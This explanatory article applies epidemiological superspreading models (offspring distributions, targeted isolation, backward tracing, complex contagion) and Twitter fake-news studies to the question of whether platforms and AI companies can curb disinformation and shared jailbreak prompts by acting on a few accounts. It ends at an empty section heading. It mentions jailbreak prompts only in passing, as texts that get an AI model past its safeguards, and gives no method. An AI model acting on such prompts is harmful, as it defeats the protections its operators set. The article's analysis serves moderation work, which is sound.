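# Does Targeting a Few Superspreaders Curb AI-Enabled Disinformation and Shared Jailbreaks?

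## What is superspreading, and how is it measured?

Superspreading is a pattern in infectious disease in which a small share of infected people cause most new infections, while most infected people infect nobody. AI-enabled disinformation and jailbreak prompts also spread from person to person, online. Disinformation is false content that people spread on purpose, and it is AI-enabled when they use AI tools to make or distribute it. Jailbreak prompts are texts that get an AI model to answer requests its safeguards should refuse. To decide whether to focus on the accounts that share the most, platforms and AI companies need a measure of how unequal the spread is, and epidemiologists already have one.

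### From an average to a distribution

Epidemiologists usually summarise how contagious a disease is with its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. R0 is the value before anyone tries to control the disease. Each generation of cases tends to outnumber the last when R is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R stays below 1.

Two diseases with the same R can still spread very differently. If ten cases cause twenty new ones, R is 2, whether each of the ten infected two people or one infected eighteen, two infected one each, and the other seven infected nobody. The offspring distribution, whose mean is R, shows the difference by giving the share of cases that cause no new cases, one new case, two, and so on.

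The number of new cases each case causes would vary somewhat even if every case were equally infectious, because one coughing passenger happens to sit beside a susceptible person and another does not. The Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, describes this kind of chance variation. An offspring distribution whose variance exceeds its mean is overdispersed, with most cases causing no new ones and a few causing many.

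The standard model of overdispersion comes from *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005). In this model, each case has its own expected number of infections caused, ν (nu), which might be high for someone who works in a crowded hospital ward and close to zero for someone who stays at home. Across cases, ν follows a gamma distribution with mean R0 and a dispersion parameter k that sets its shape. Values of ν cluster around R0 when k is large, but when k is small, most are near zero and a few are far above the average.

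Luck then comes on top. A person whose ν is 3 will not infect exactly three people; the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3. Combining the gamma and the Poisson steps gives a negative binomial distribution for the number of people whom a randomly chosen case infects. Its variance is

variance = R0(1 + R0/k)

which multiplies out to R0 + R0²/k. The R0 is the contribution of luck, and R0²/k is the contribution of differences between cases. As k grows, the R0²/k term shrinks towards nothing and the model turns back into a plain Poisson.

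The share of cases that infect nobody follows from the same two steps. A case with expected number ν infects nobody with probability e^(−ν), and averaging that over the gamma distribution gives

share infecting nobody = (1 + R0/k)^(−k)

The estimates for the SARS outbreak in Singapore are R0 = 1.63 and k = 0.16. R0/k is therefore about 10.2, and the variance is 1.63 × (1 + 10.2), or about 18. Chance accounts for only 1.63 of that. The share of cases that infect nobody is 11.2^(−0.16), or 68%, compared with 20% if every patient had been equally infectious.

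### What the disease data look like

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues obtained such estimates from contact tracing, in which health workers ask patients whom they have been near and work out who infected whom. Across eight diseases that pass directly between people, they often found a highly skewed distribution. In Singapore, 73% of SARS cases had an expected number of infections below 1, and 6% had an expected number above 8.

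Not every disease spreads this way. *Getting started with {superspreading}*, the guide to a software package for these calculations, compares the SARS figures with an Ebola estimate from the same 2005 paper (R = 1.5, k = 5.1). The averages are close, but a single Ebola case has a 51% chance of starting a sustained epidemic, compared with 12% for a single SARS case. Most introductions of SARS (arrivals from outside, such as one infected traveller) die out because the traveller infects nobody. Those that take hold tend to grow explosively.

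Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also proposed counting a case as a superspreading event when it infects more people than 99% of cases would if luck were the only source of variation. For SARS in Singapore, that means infecting more than five people. Under the fitted model, about 9% of cases meet this definition, and they cause roughly 69% of all infections. More loosely, superspreaders are the small group that causes a stated large share of the spread, often 80%.

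That 80% comes from an older rule of thumb. *Exposure versus Susceptibility as Alternative Bases for New Approaches to Surveillance*, a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, credits Woolhouse and colleagues with formalising the "20/80 rule", by which 20% of hosts contribute at least 80% of transmission potential. The rule concerns how many contacts people have, which researchers can count reasonably well for sexually transmitted infections or mosquito bites. It leaves out how infectious people are per contact, which can be just as uneven. *Quantifying the Contribution of Hosts with Different Parasite Concentrations to the Transmission* reports that, for a disease carried by sand flies in Ethiopia, the 3% or so of infected people with the most parasites in their blood accounted for about 60% of transmission. Under the negative binomial model, about 13% of SARS cases in Singapore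 caused 80% of infections.

COVID-19 has by far the most estimates of k of any disease, and they differ. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) used early counts of imported and local cases in each country and put k at about 0.1, with about 10% of cases causing 80% of the spread. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* (He and colleagues, 2020) used records of 9,120 patients in China, put k at 0.70, and concluded that control had to reach almost every case. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reviewed 28 studies and gave a pooled estimate of 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.60, so COVID-19 was overdispersed but probably less so than SARS.

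The study estimates behind that pooled figure range widely, from 0.04 to 2.97, and the share of cases causing 80% of infections ranges from 8.7% to 32.3%. The 2.97 looks doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that 5–10% of cases caused 80% of the spread. Wegehaupt and colleagues took the 2.97 from an earlier review. Even without it, the estimates are consistent with anything from extreme to fairly mild concentration.

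Estimates of k depend heavily on how researchers treat cases with no recorded onward infection, which are also the easiest cases to miss. Some of these people infected nobody, and others infected someone the tracers never found. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* compares estimates with and without such cases. Leaving them out raised k about tenfold. The typical SARS outbreak then had a k of 0.87, only mildly overdispersed, and Ebola and influenza no longer counted as overdispersed.

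A case may have a high ν because of something lasting about the person or because of where that person happened to be one evening, and k does not distinguish the two. Only a lasting cause could allow anyone to identify the superspreader in advance. For malaria in Uganda, *Pareto rules for malaria super-spreaders and super-spreading* attributes about half of the variation in mosquito biting to chance in the environment, so it predicts only modest gains from targeting particular people.

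### Volume, reach and offspring online

These measures can be applied to the internet by defining a "case" as an account that shares something and its "offspring" as the new sharers it causes. R is then the average number of new sharers per sharer. These definitions work for both false news stories and jailbreak prompts, but someone who copies a prompt and uses it privately is not a sharer, however much harm that use may do.

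Disinformation is especially hard to measure because the term implies intent, which usually can't be seen in the data. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022) counted tweets that linked to any of 738 sites on a list compiled by professional fact-checkers. This common approach includes the occasional accurate article from a low-credibility site, misses false articles from credible sites, and doesn't distinguish people who lied deliberately from people who believed the story.

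Studies of online "superspreaders" also tend to run together three different quantities:

- **Volume** is how much an account posts.
- **Reach** is how many people see what it posts.
- **Offspring** are the new sharers it causes.

An account can score high on volume or reach and still produce no offspring, meaning new sharers. An account that posts the same false story forty times a day to no followers has high volume but no reach or offspring. A celebrity who mentions the story once may reach a million people, but has no offspring if none of them passes it on. An obscure user whose single post leads thirty friends to repost it has more offspring than either. Counting the new sharers each sharer produces gives an offspring distribution, which is the only one of these measures that corresponds to what epidemiologists measured for SARS.

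The total number of links to a website doesn't show how many users they originated from. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) gives the example of a website whose links appear 100 times on a platform, either because 100 users each posted one or because 99 users reshared one user's post. The study found that many accounts on both Twitter and Facebook posted links to unreliable sites, but only a small group had their posts widely shared. Content can also reach many people without much resharing. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) found that around the 2020 US election, most content spread by broadcast, mainly from Facebook Pages to their many followers, whereas misinformation spread through long chains of resharing between individual users.

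DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues compared several ways of ranking accounts, including the number of followers, which roughly indicates reach, and the number of retweets their posts received, which is closer to offspring. They noted that earlier studies each defined superspreaders differently. A finding that a tiny percentage of accounts is responsible for most misinformation may therefore refer to volume in one paper and to retweets in another.

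Even a count of retweets earned is not quite a count of offspring. Suppose Ann posts a story, Bob reshares it, and Carol sees Bob's reshare and reshares it too. Carol is Bob's offspring, but Twitter's data list both Bob and Carol under Ann, so Ann appears to have two offspring and Bob none. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. A cascade is the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. They took 10,000 Twitter cascades from around the 2022 US midterm elections and a smaller set from Bluesky, then rebuilt the trees by assigning each reshare a probable parent, favouring accounts that had many followers or had shared the post recently.

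Influence was much less concentrated in the rebuilt trees. The top accounts also changed. Of the Twitter accounts on either top-5% list, only about 10% were on both. Nobody can check which version is right because the true chains were not recorded, and DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues do not claim that their version is right. González-Bailón and colleagues used Facebook's internal logs, which record whose post a person clicked to reshare, but the person may have first noticed the content in another post.

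There are a few direct measurements of online offspring. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, reconstructed retweet trees from two collections of tweets. Among tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, each retweet led to an average of 0.46 further retweets. Among tweets carrying web links in October 2010, the average was 0.90, although the sampling favoured popular links. Both collections have the missing-zeros problem because they left out posts that nobody retweeted, so these averages come from further down the trees. R was below 1 in both collections, so a typical cascade would have died out without intervention.

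When R is low, chance alone can make spread look concentrated. If every retweet in the referendum data had the same expected number of offspring, 0.46, then 63% would have none by chance, and about 28% would produce 80% of the next round. That is close to the 20/80 rule, even without superspreaders. At an R of 2.5, it would take 57% of retweets to produce the same 80%, so a concentration figure means little without the R that goes with it. The referendum data are more concentrated than chance would explain. The curve that Gleeson and colleagues fitted implies that about 80% of retweets had no offspring and that roughly 11% produced 80% of the next round.

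Gleeson and colleagues fitted that curve with a truncated power law, not a negative binomial. In a negative binomial distribution, very large numbers of offspring become rare exponentially fast. A truncated power law falls much more slowly before its cut-off, which makes the occasional retweet with hundreds of offspring more likely. The shape is unsettled for diseases too. *The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) describes the COVID-19 offspring distribution as certainly skewed, but its shape as still unclear. A value of k therefore does not transfer directly from an epidemic to a platform. It is safer to compare proportions, such as the percentage of sharers who cause 80% of new sharers, and to state R alongside them.

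## When does acting on a few spreaders beat acting on everyone?

About 68% of SARS cases in Singapore infected nobody, so isolating a randomly chosen patient would usually have prevented no infections, while isolating a superspreader could have stopped a whole outbreak. The benefit of targeting superspreaders depends on how many separate outbreaks health workers have to stop and whether they can recognise the superspreaders in time.

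*Moving beyond averages* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, 2006) compares three policies at the same level of effort, c, which runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (no transmission). A population-wide cut reduces everyone's infectiousness by the fraction c, as a general reduction in social contact might. Random isolation stops a randomly chosen fraction c of cases from infecting anyone. Targeted isolation stops the same fraction of cases but takes half of them from the most infectious 20%.

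The population-wide cut and random isolation both reduce R from R0 to (1 − c)R0, so anyone who looked only at the average would call them equivalent. (Equal c does not mean equal cost. Halving everyone's contacts and isolating half of all patients burden different people by different amounts.)

### The chance that an outbreak takes off

Let q be the probability that a chain of infection started by one case eventually dies out. If that case infects two people, both of their chains have to die out, which happens with probability q². If it infects j people, the probability is q^j. Averaging over the offspring distribution gives

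q = g(q), where g(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + …

and p_j is the probability that a case infects exactly j people. Mathematicians call g the generating function of the distribution. When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1 and every outbreak dies out. When R is above 1, q is the solution below 1, and a major outbreak follows with probability 1 − q.

For the negative binomial model, the generating function is

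g(s) = (1 + (R0/k)(1 − s))^(−k)

At R0 = 3 and without control measures, the chance q that an outbreak from a single introduced case dies out is 6% if all cases are equally infectious and 76% if infectiousness varies as much as estimated for SARS (k = 0.16).

A population-wide cut replaces R0 with (1 − c)R0:

g(s) = (1 + ((1 − c)R0/k)(1 − s))^(−k)

Random isolation leaves R0 as it was but gives each case a probability c of infecting nobody:

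g(s) = c + (1 − c)(1 + (R0/k)(1 − s))^(−k)

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues report a proof that random isolation always gives the higher chance of extinction, for any c too small to bring R down to 1. A short substitution shows by how much. Write x for the chance of a major outbreak under the population-wide cut and y for the chance under random isolation. Putting q = 1 − x into the first equation and q = 1 − y into the second gives

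x = 1 − (1 + (1 − c)R0x/k)^(−k)

y = (1 − c)[1 − (1 + R0y/k)^(−k)]

Substituting y = (1 − c)z cancels the factor (1 − c) on both sides and leaves z = 1 − (1 + (1 − c)R0z/k)^(−k), which is the equation for x. Therefore z = x and y = (1 − c)x. Random isolation makes a major outbreak (1 − c) times as likely as the population-wide cut does, for any k.

The same result can be seen without algebra. Under random isolation, only cases who escape isolation can infect anyone. If c = 0.5, each person they infect has a 50% chance of escaping too, just as each infection that would have happened still has a 50% chance of happening under the population-wide cut. So the tree of escaped cases grows in the same way as the tree of all cases under the population-wide cut. The only difference is that random isolation also has a chance c of stopping the first case.

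This advantage is rather narrow, and it shrinks if the first case arrives before the controls. With R0 = 3, k = 0.16 and c = 0.5, the chance of a major outbreak is about 5% under random isolation and 10% under the population-wide cut. If the first case spreads freely and control begins with the people it infected, the chances rise to 10% and 16%.

Random isolation also doesn't reduce the average number of cases more than a population-wide cut does, because both policies leave the same R and therefore the same expected number of cases in every generation. Since random isolation at c = 0.5 allows half as many major outbreaks, those outbreaks have to be about twice as large on average. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues warn that when isolation fails to stop an outbreak, the outbreak grows more explosively than it would have under a population-wide cut.

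### Many introductions

A health service that faces one infected traveller cares a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 10%. But travellers keep arriving. If each introduction has a probability p of starting a major outbreak, the chance that at least one of n introductions does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For R0 = 3, k = 0.16 and c = 0.5, this gives:

| Introductions | No control | Population-wide cut | Random isolation |
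|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 74% | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 88% | 65% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 93% |

The twofold difference in risk per introduction matters less as introductions accumulate. After twenty, the chance of at least one major outbreak is 88% under the population-wide cut and 65% under random isolation, and by fifty little difference remains. On average, the first major outbreak arrives after about ten introductions under the population-wide cut and about twenty under random isolation. That delay may be very valuable if a vaccine is on the way. It is worth much less if the introductions never stop, and online they may not, because anyone can post a new false claim or jailbreak prompt at any time.

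Many online cascades also have an R below 1 before any intervention, as in both tweet collections that Gleeson and colleagues studied. Every such cascade dies out, but a platform can change the average size, which is 1/(1 − R) sharers including the original poster. At R = 0.9 that is 10 sharers. Cutting everyone's influence by a fifth lowers R to 0.72 and the average to 3.6. Stopping a random fifth of sharers from causing any new ones has the same effect, so random isolation has no advantage over a uniform cut when total sharing is what matters.

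A lasting gain therefore requires a policy that lowers R more than in proportion to the effort it takes, and only singling out the top spreaders does that.

### What targeting adds

In the gamma model with k = 0.16, the most infectious 20% of cases cause about 88% of expected infections. If R0 is 3, control must block two thirds of transmission to bring R down to 1. Random isolation would have to reach 67% of all cases to do this, but targeted isolation would need to reach only about 29%. Half of the isolated cases would come from the top group, which is enough to cover 73% of that group and 18% of everyone else.

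Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues found in 2005 that focusing half of the control effort on the most infectious 20% of cases was up to three times as effective at containing outbreaks as isolating cases at random. This benefit depends on how much infectiousness varies between cases, and it disappears if all cases are equally infectious.

More generally, suppose a targeted group would cause a share S of all new infections and health workers catch a fraction F of the group, weighted by infectiousness, before those people infect anyone. They block S × F of transmission, so R falls to R0(1 − S × F). This is below 1 only if

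(share of spread due to the targeted group) × (fraction of it caught) > 1 − 1/R0

Under the 20/80 rule, S is 0.8. With an R0 of 1.2, catching a little over a fifth of the top group is enough to bring R below 1. With an R0 of 3, health workers have to catch more than 83% of it. At an R0 of 5 or above, even catching every superspreader does not bring R below 1, because the remaining 80% of people can keep the disease going.

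That remainder matters more as control improves. *Sub-spreading events limit the reliable elimination of heterogeneous epidemics* compares measures that reduce average spread by the same amount, starting from a reproduction number of 3. It finds that limiting the largest events reduces variability most while the reproduction number is still high. As that number falls, acting on low-level spread does more.

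The condition also counts a superspreader as either caught or missed, although catching one later prevents fewer infections. Isolating someone after half of their infections have happened should count as half a catch.

### Core groups

The case for targeting is older than the work on SARS. Epidemiologists who study sexually transmitted disease have long distinguished a "core group" of people with many partners. In *Heterogeneities in the transmission of infectious agents*, Woolhouse, Dye and colleagues (1997) estimated the effect of targeting from ten sets of data on sexual partners, insect bites and contact with infested water. In nine of them, removing the top 20% of people or households reduced R by more than 80%. In the tenth, a survey of French adults, only 13% had had a new sexual partner in the past year, so the other 87% contributed nothing to R.

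Core groups matter so much because the same behaviour makes people more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on. Someone who changes partners ten times as often as a neighbour is about ten times as likely to be infected and would then infect about ten times as many people, so they contribute a hundred times as much to the spread. This is why R0 is proportional to the average of the *squared* rate of partner change in the model that Woolhouse and colleagues used. The variation in partner numbers in a British survey of 15,111 adults made R0 nearly 14 times what it would be if everyone had the same number of partners.

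When a small core of people causes most transmission, mass treatment is harder, because covering a random 20% of the population misses most of the core. Targeting is easier, but Woolhouse and colleagues attached several conditions. A programme that misses part of the core will do much less than expected. Finding and treating the core must cost less than treating everyone. The same people must also stay in the core, or health workers must keep identifying who is in it. Woolhouse and colleagues had some evidence of this stability for malaria, since the ranking of households by mosquito numbers changed little over 12 months in Tanzania and 28 months in Papua New Guinea. They had no comparable evidence for sexual behaviour.

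Their calculation also assumes that each targeted person stops spreading entirely and that everyone else spreads as much as before. That is reasonable for a vaccinated patient, because nobody else takes on the infections that patient would have caused. It is less safe for a suspended account, because its followers may find the same story elsewhere and the person or organisation running it may open another account. If other accounts spread half of what the removed accounts would have spread, the gain from removing them is halved.

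### Hubs, with and without a map

Network researchers study the same problem by drawing people as points and contacts as links, and they call the points with the most links hubs. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared immunising hubs with immunising points at random in two simulated networks. All points had roughly the same number of links in the first network, while in the second most had few and a handful had very many.

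In their model, an infection persists when its spreading rate exceeds a threshold

threshold = (average of d) / (average of d²)

where d is the number of links each point has. A few hubs with enormous values of d raise the average of d² far more than they raise the average of d, and so push the threshold towards zero. Immunising at random slows the infection but leaves most hubs in place. On the very unequal network, random immunisation could eradicate the infection only by covering practically everyone, whereas immunising the best-connected 16% was enough. On the even network, it took about 38% either way, and aiming at the best-connected points made no difference.

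Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran the model on a map of part of the internet, with 6,313 points. Immunising a random 25% of the points cut the level of infection by less than half, but immunising a very small percentage eliminated it when those points were hubs.

Identifying the hubs directly requires knowing who is connected to whom. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham) describes a method that avoids this by picking people at random, asking each to name a random acquaintance, and immunising the acquaintance. Someone with a hundred acquaintances has a hundred chances of being named, so the method tends to reach hubs. In networks where some people have far more connections than others, it reduced the fraction that had to be immune from nearly 100% to about 25%.

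*Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) refined the method by asking people to name an acquaintance with more links than themselves, or with more than a set number, and found this significantly more effective on three real social networks. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, describes another variant that follows contacts at random from person to person and immunises everyone along the way. A platform already has a map of who follows whom, so these methods seem more useful for a community spread over several sites, each of which has only part of the map.

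In these models, every link carries the infection at the same rate, so a hub is automatically a superspreader. On social media, an account's follower count measures how many people it reaches, not how many reshare its posts. Suspending the largest accounts therefore removes the ones that cause the most new sharing only if followers are equally ready to reshare posts from any account they follow.

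### Tracing an infection back to its source

Random acquaintances tend to be well connected, and the person who infected someone is even more likely to be. Contact tracers usually work forwards, looking for people a known patient may have infected. Backward tracing looks for whoever infected the patient, and then for that person's other contacts.

A source who infected ten people has ten chances of coming to the tracers' attention. One who infected a single person has one chance, and someone who infected nobody cannot turn up at all. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, showed that under the negative binomial model, the source of a randomly chosen case has on average infected

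1 + R(1 + 1/k)

people, including the known patient. At R = 1.2 and k = 0.2 that is 8.2, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary case. There is a 62% chance that the source infected at least five people, while only about 6% of all cases do. Backward tracing thus finds superspreaders without anyone having to know in advance what they look like. In the simulations of Endo and colleagues, adding it to forward tracing prevented two to three times as many later infections.

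Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues calculated in *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020) that tracing an infection forwards reaches people in proportion to how many contacts they have, while tracing it backwards reaches them roughly in proportion to the square of that number. They concluded from simulations that backward tracing was "profoundly more effective" and prevented around 20 infections for each person isolated.

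Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, accepted the bias towards well-connected people but disputed the size of the benefit that Kojaku and colleagues had reported. Kojaku and colleagues ran a simulated epidemic to its end, then went back, isolated certain people, and counted everyone further down those people's branches of the transmission tree as saved. But many of the people counted as saved had other infected contacts and would have caught the disease from one of them instead.

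When Juul and Strogatz simulated tracing while the epidemic was still spreading, each isolation prevented about two infections, or about one if infectiousness peaked around the onset of symptoms, as with COVID-19. To check that the order of events was responsible, they repeated the two-stage method with their own model, and the estimate rose back to 24. Backward tracing did slightly better when people were equally infectious throughout their illness, and forward tracing did slightly better for the pattern resembling COVID-19. With only 5% of infections detected, the choice of direction changed the total number infected by less than 2% in either case.

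The same mistake is easy to make with social media data. A dismantling analysis deletes accounts from a past record of sharing and counts how much sharing disappears with them. If people who saw a false story from a deleted account would have seen it from someone else an hour later, the count is too high, possibly by a lot.

Backward tracing has had a mixed record in practice. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* (Boelsums, van de Luitgaarden and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt in Rotterdam in early 2021 that started from 7,448 people who had tested positive. The health service already had the likely source on file for 53% of them. After excluding people who could not name a source, or could name only a place, the tracers had 62 patients and 133 possible sources left. Only four of the 133 qualified for further tracing, and the tracers found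 no new confirmed cases. The work took about one extra working day per patient.

This result is weaker evidence about backward tracing in general than it may seem, because the Netherlands was in partial lockdown, with restaurants closed and home visits discouraged, so there were few large gatherings to discover. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, made this objection on behalf of the UK Health Security Agency, and added that the method should work best for chains that the authorities don't already know about. Boelsums and colleagues cite a study of students in Leuven, Belgium, in which asking about contacts over the seven days before symptoms, instead of two, found 42% more cases. Delay is harder to explain away. In Rotterdam, tracers first spoke to a patient a median of four days after symptoms began, by which time the source had usually been infectious for even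 longer.

Online, a platform's records can in principle make backward tracing almost instant, but the recorded source may not be where a person first came across the story.

### Places instead of people

Backward tracing often leads to an event. Kojaku and colleagues give the example of the Shincheonji Church in South Korea, where one superspreading event led to more than 5,000 cases, over half of the country's total at the time. It would have been hard to prevent this by studying the worshippers. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues note that the people who infected many others in the 2003 SARS epidemic shared no obvious characteristics that would have identified them in advance.

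If ν, a person's expected number of infections, depended entirely on circumstances, and each person drew a new value on every occasion, isolating last month's superspreaders would be no better than isolating people at random. Health authorities could still act on places if the same kinds of place kept producing large outbreaks. Kojaku and colleagues simulated this with 200,000 people and 50,000 gatherings, and found that gatherings are traced in roughly the same way as people, in proportion to the square of the number who attend. Closing the ten most frequently traced gatherings at each step substantially lowered the peak of the epidemic, although this estimate relies on the two-stage method that Juul and Strogatz criticised.

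Acting on places also doesn't require knowing who is infected, which helps when cases are numerous. *Time-varying overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, which analyses contact tracing in Yamagata prefecture, Japan, points out that tracers cannot investigate the source of every infection during a surge. It recommends limiting how many people can be in restaurants and bars and holding fewer large gatherings.

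The closest online equivalents are probably large groups, forums and lists of trending posts. If a false story spreads widely whenever it reaches one of these, no matter who posts it, limiting how far posts travel from there will do more than suspending the person who posted it.

### When one exposure is not enough

In all of these models, one contact with an infected person can be enough to infect someone. Viruses spread this way, but people often want to see several others do something before they do it themselves, particularly if it is risky, open to doubt, or takes money or effort. The sociologist Damon Centola calls this complex contagion.

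Hubs have less power under complex contagion, where people adopt a behaviour only after seeing it from several others. If an account has 10,000 followers and 1% of them will repeat a claim after seeing it once, that account alone produces 100 new sharers. If people repeat the claim only after seeing it from three different accounts, the hub alone produces none, however many followers it has. The claim spreads best where the same people follow many of the same accounts, because each of them then sees it several times. Hubs may also be slower to adopt it themselves. Someone who waits until a tenth of their contacts have adopted a behaviour needs to see 2 adopters if they have 20 contacts, but 200 if they have 2,000.

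Suspending a hub still removes one exposure for each of its followers, which can matter for those who would otherwise have had exactly three. But most of the effect depends on whether the other accounts in the cluster keep posting the claim. If they do, a measure that slightly reduces everyone's exposure could prevent more sharing than suspending the most prominent account.

The right model probably depends on what people share. Reposting a headline takes one click and may need only one exposure. Deciding that an election was stolen, or making the effort to try an unfamiliar jailbreak prompt, may take more persuasion.

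### Conditions for targeting to work

Acting on a few spreaders of false content or jailbreak prompts should do more than the same effort spread over everyone if:

- a small share of sharers causes most new sharers, and by a wider margin than chance alone would produce at that R;
- the same accounts, or the same places, stay at the top from one month or one story to the next;
- a platform or AI company can recognise them before most of their spreading is done;
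- their audiences are slow to find a substitute, and the operators behind them are slow to return;
- fresh introductions are few enough that stopping one chain is not soon undone by the next.

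## How few accounts share most false and AI-generated content?

In the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, well under 1% of the Twitter accounts that researchers followed posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. AI-generated content seems to come from a much larger share of accounts, although the main study is easy to misread. Nearly all of these figures measure how much each account posts. The case for targeting superspreaders depends on how many others each account prompts to start sharing, which researchers know far less about.

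### Fake news in 2016 and 2020

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched American voter records to Twitter accounts and tracked 16,442 of them from August to early December 2016. They counted links to 300 fake news sites, which look like news outlets but lack the editorial checks that make news reliable. About 0.1% of the accounts posted 79.8% of the links. That is about 16 people, so another sample could easily have given a somewhat different percentage.

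The audience for fake news was also small. Grinberg and colleagues estimated what each person could have seen from the accounts they followed, and found that 1% of the panel received 80% of the fake news links. Many of the accounts that posted or received the most political news were also among the heaviest sharers of fake news. This pattern somewhat resembles the core groups that account for much of the spread of sexually transmitted disease.

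Outside this small group, people who saw a political link that suited their own side were about as likely to share it whether it led to a fake news site or a real one. So most people may have shared little fake news because they saw little of it. Seven websites also accounted for more than half of all exposures to fake news. A platform could act on those sites without deciding which users to suspend.

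Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with a panel 40 times as large. It contained 664,391 registered voters who had posted or liked something between July and November. The researchers matched a voter to an account only if the full name was unique in the voter's city or state, both in the voter file and on Twitter.

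On an average day, 7% of the political news links the panel posted went to fake news sites. 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of the fake news links. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues call these people supersharers.

Chance explains very little of this concentration. The average panel member posted about 0.01 fake news links a day, or roughly one over the four months of the study. If chance alone had determined who posted them, it would have taken between a third and a half of the panel to produce 80% of the links.

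*Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) reports that fake news was more concentrated among a few people than 99% of topics in the panel's tweets. The researchers were testing a more serious possibility, that a few enthusiasts post most of the tweets on every topic. They used a language model to sort about 12 million of the tweets into topics. For each topic they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone posts equally and approaches 1 if a few people post nearly everything. Fake news was also more concentrated than topics with a similar number of tweets or people posting.

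It took 11,199 people to produce 80% of the panel's links to reliable political news sites, about five times as many as for fake news.

These percentages all refer to links to certain websites, and many articles on those websites are not known to be false. The researchers read a random sample of 50 articles from fake news sites and found that fact-checkers had already debunked the main claim in 17 of them. For other news sites, the figure was 1 in 50. Some of the remaining 33 articles may contain falsehoods that nobody had checked, but others were probably accurate. Shares of individual false stories could be concentrated among fewer or more accounts than links to the sites that publish them.

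Supersharers posted an average of 15.9 links to political news a day, of which 2.8 went to fake news sites. Suspending one of them would therefore remove nearly five other political links for every link to a fake news site.

### Who the supersharers were

The average supersharer in 2020 was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member. Women made up 59% of supersharers, compared with half of the panel. Republicans and residents of Florida, Arizona and Texas were also overrepresented. The heaviest sharers in 2016 were also disproportionately Republican, female and aged 50 or over, according to the University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, 'supersharers' spread majority of fake news* (2019).

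The difference between men and women is less robust than the others. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found it only among Republicans, and it was no longer statistically significant when they widened the group to include the people behind 89% of the links. They also could not tell why supersharers shared the links. Supersharers might have been trying to mislead people, campaigning for something they believed, or not thinking much about accuracy. Only sharing intended to mislead would meet the usual definition of disinformation.

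Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of the 2016 accounts were "cyborgs", run by people who used software to post automatically. The larger study found little sign of this. At most about 7% of supersharers looked like bots, and the group posted at much the same times of day as everyone else.

Supersharers stood out for their retweeting. Retweets made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's posts, compared with 32.7% for the average panel member, and only about 6% of supersharers' posts were original. They typically retweeted by hand, over and over.

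This matters for targeting because someone who retweets a story is spreading another account's post. The accounts that wrote the original posts may not be among the 2,107 supersharers, in which case they would remain on the platform even if it suspended every supersharer. Supersharers may also have prompted plenty of new sharing, but a count of links does not measure that, and Twitter's data attribute any further retweets to the original poster.

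The 80% figure is a share of posts, not of new sharers. Using it as S in the condition for bringing R below 1 would mean assuming that each link from a supersharer causes as many new sharers as a link from anyone else. The real value of S could be lower if followers tire of accounts that post all day, or higher if supersharers have bigger and more receptive audiences.

### How far their posts reached

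There is some evidence that people paid attention to supersharers. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, compared with 163 for the median panel member. Supersharers also drew replies, retweets and quotes from more people, relative to their number of followers in the panel, than any comparison group did.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. Among the tenth of the panel whose feeds contained the most fake news, 22% did. For the average follower, 4.1% of the political news available from the accounts they followed came from fake news sites, compared with 1.7% for the average panel member.

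But supersharers provided only 24% of the fake news available to their average follower, and they were the only source for just 11% of followers. If all 2,107 accounts had disappeared, the average follower would still have had access to about three quarters of that fake news. Targeting these accounts therefore looks much less promising than their 80% share of fake news links would suggest.

The comparison somewhat understates what targeting could achieve, because the panel covers only about 3% of adult American Twitter users. Some of the other suppliers must have been supersharers outside the panel. If the remaining 97% of users behaved like the panel, the United States had about 70,000 supersharers, and more than 5.2% of voters on Twitter followed one. The exposure estimates also leave out posts that Twitter recommended from accounts people did not follow.

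A platform that acted on this group would therefore have to deal with tens of thousands of people, most of them apparently ordinary voters. They would still be a tiny fraction of all users, but dealing with them is a very different task from finding the 16 people in the first panel.

### AI-generated text and images

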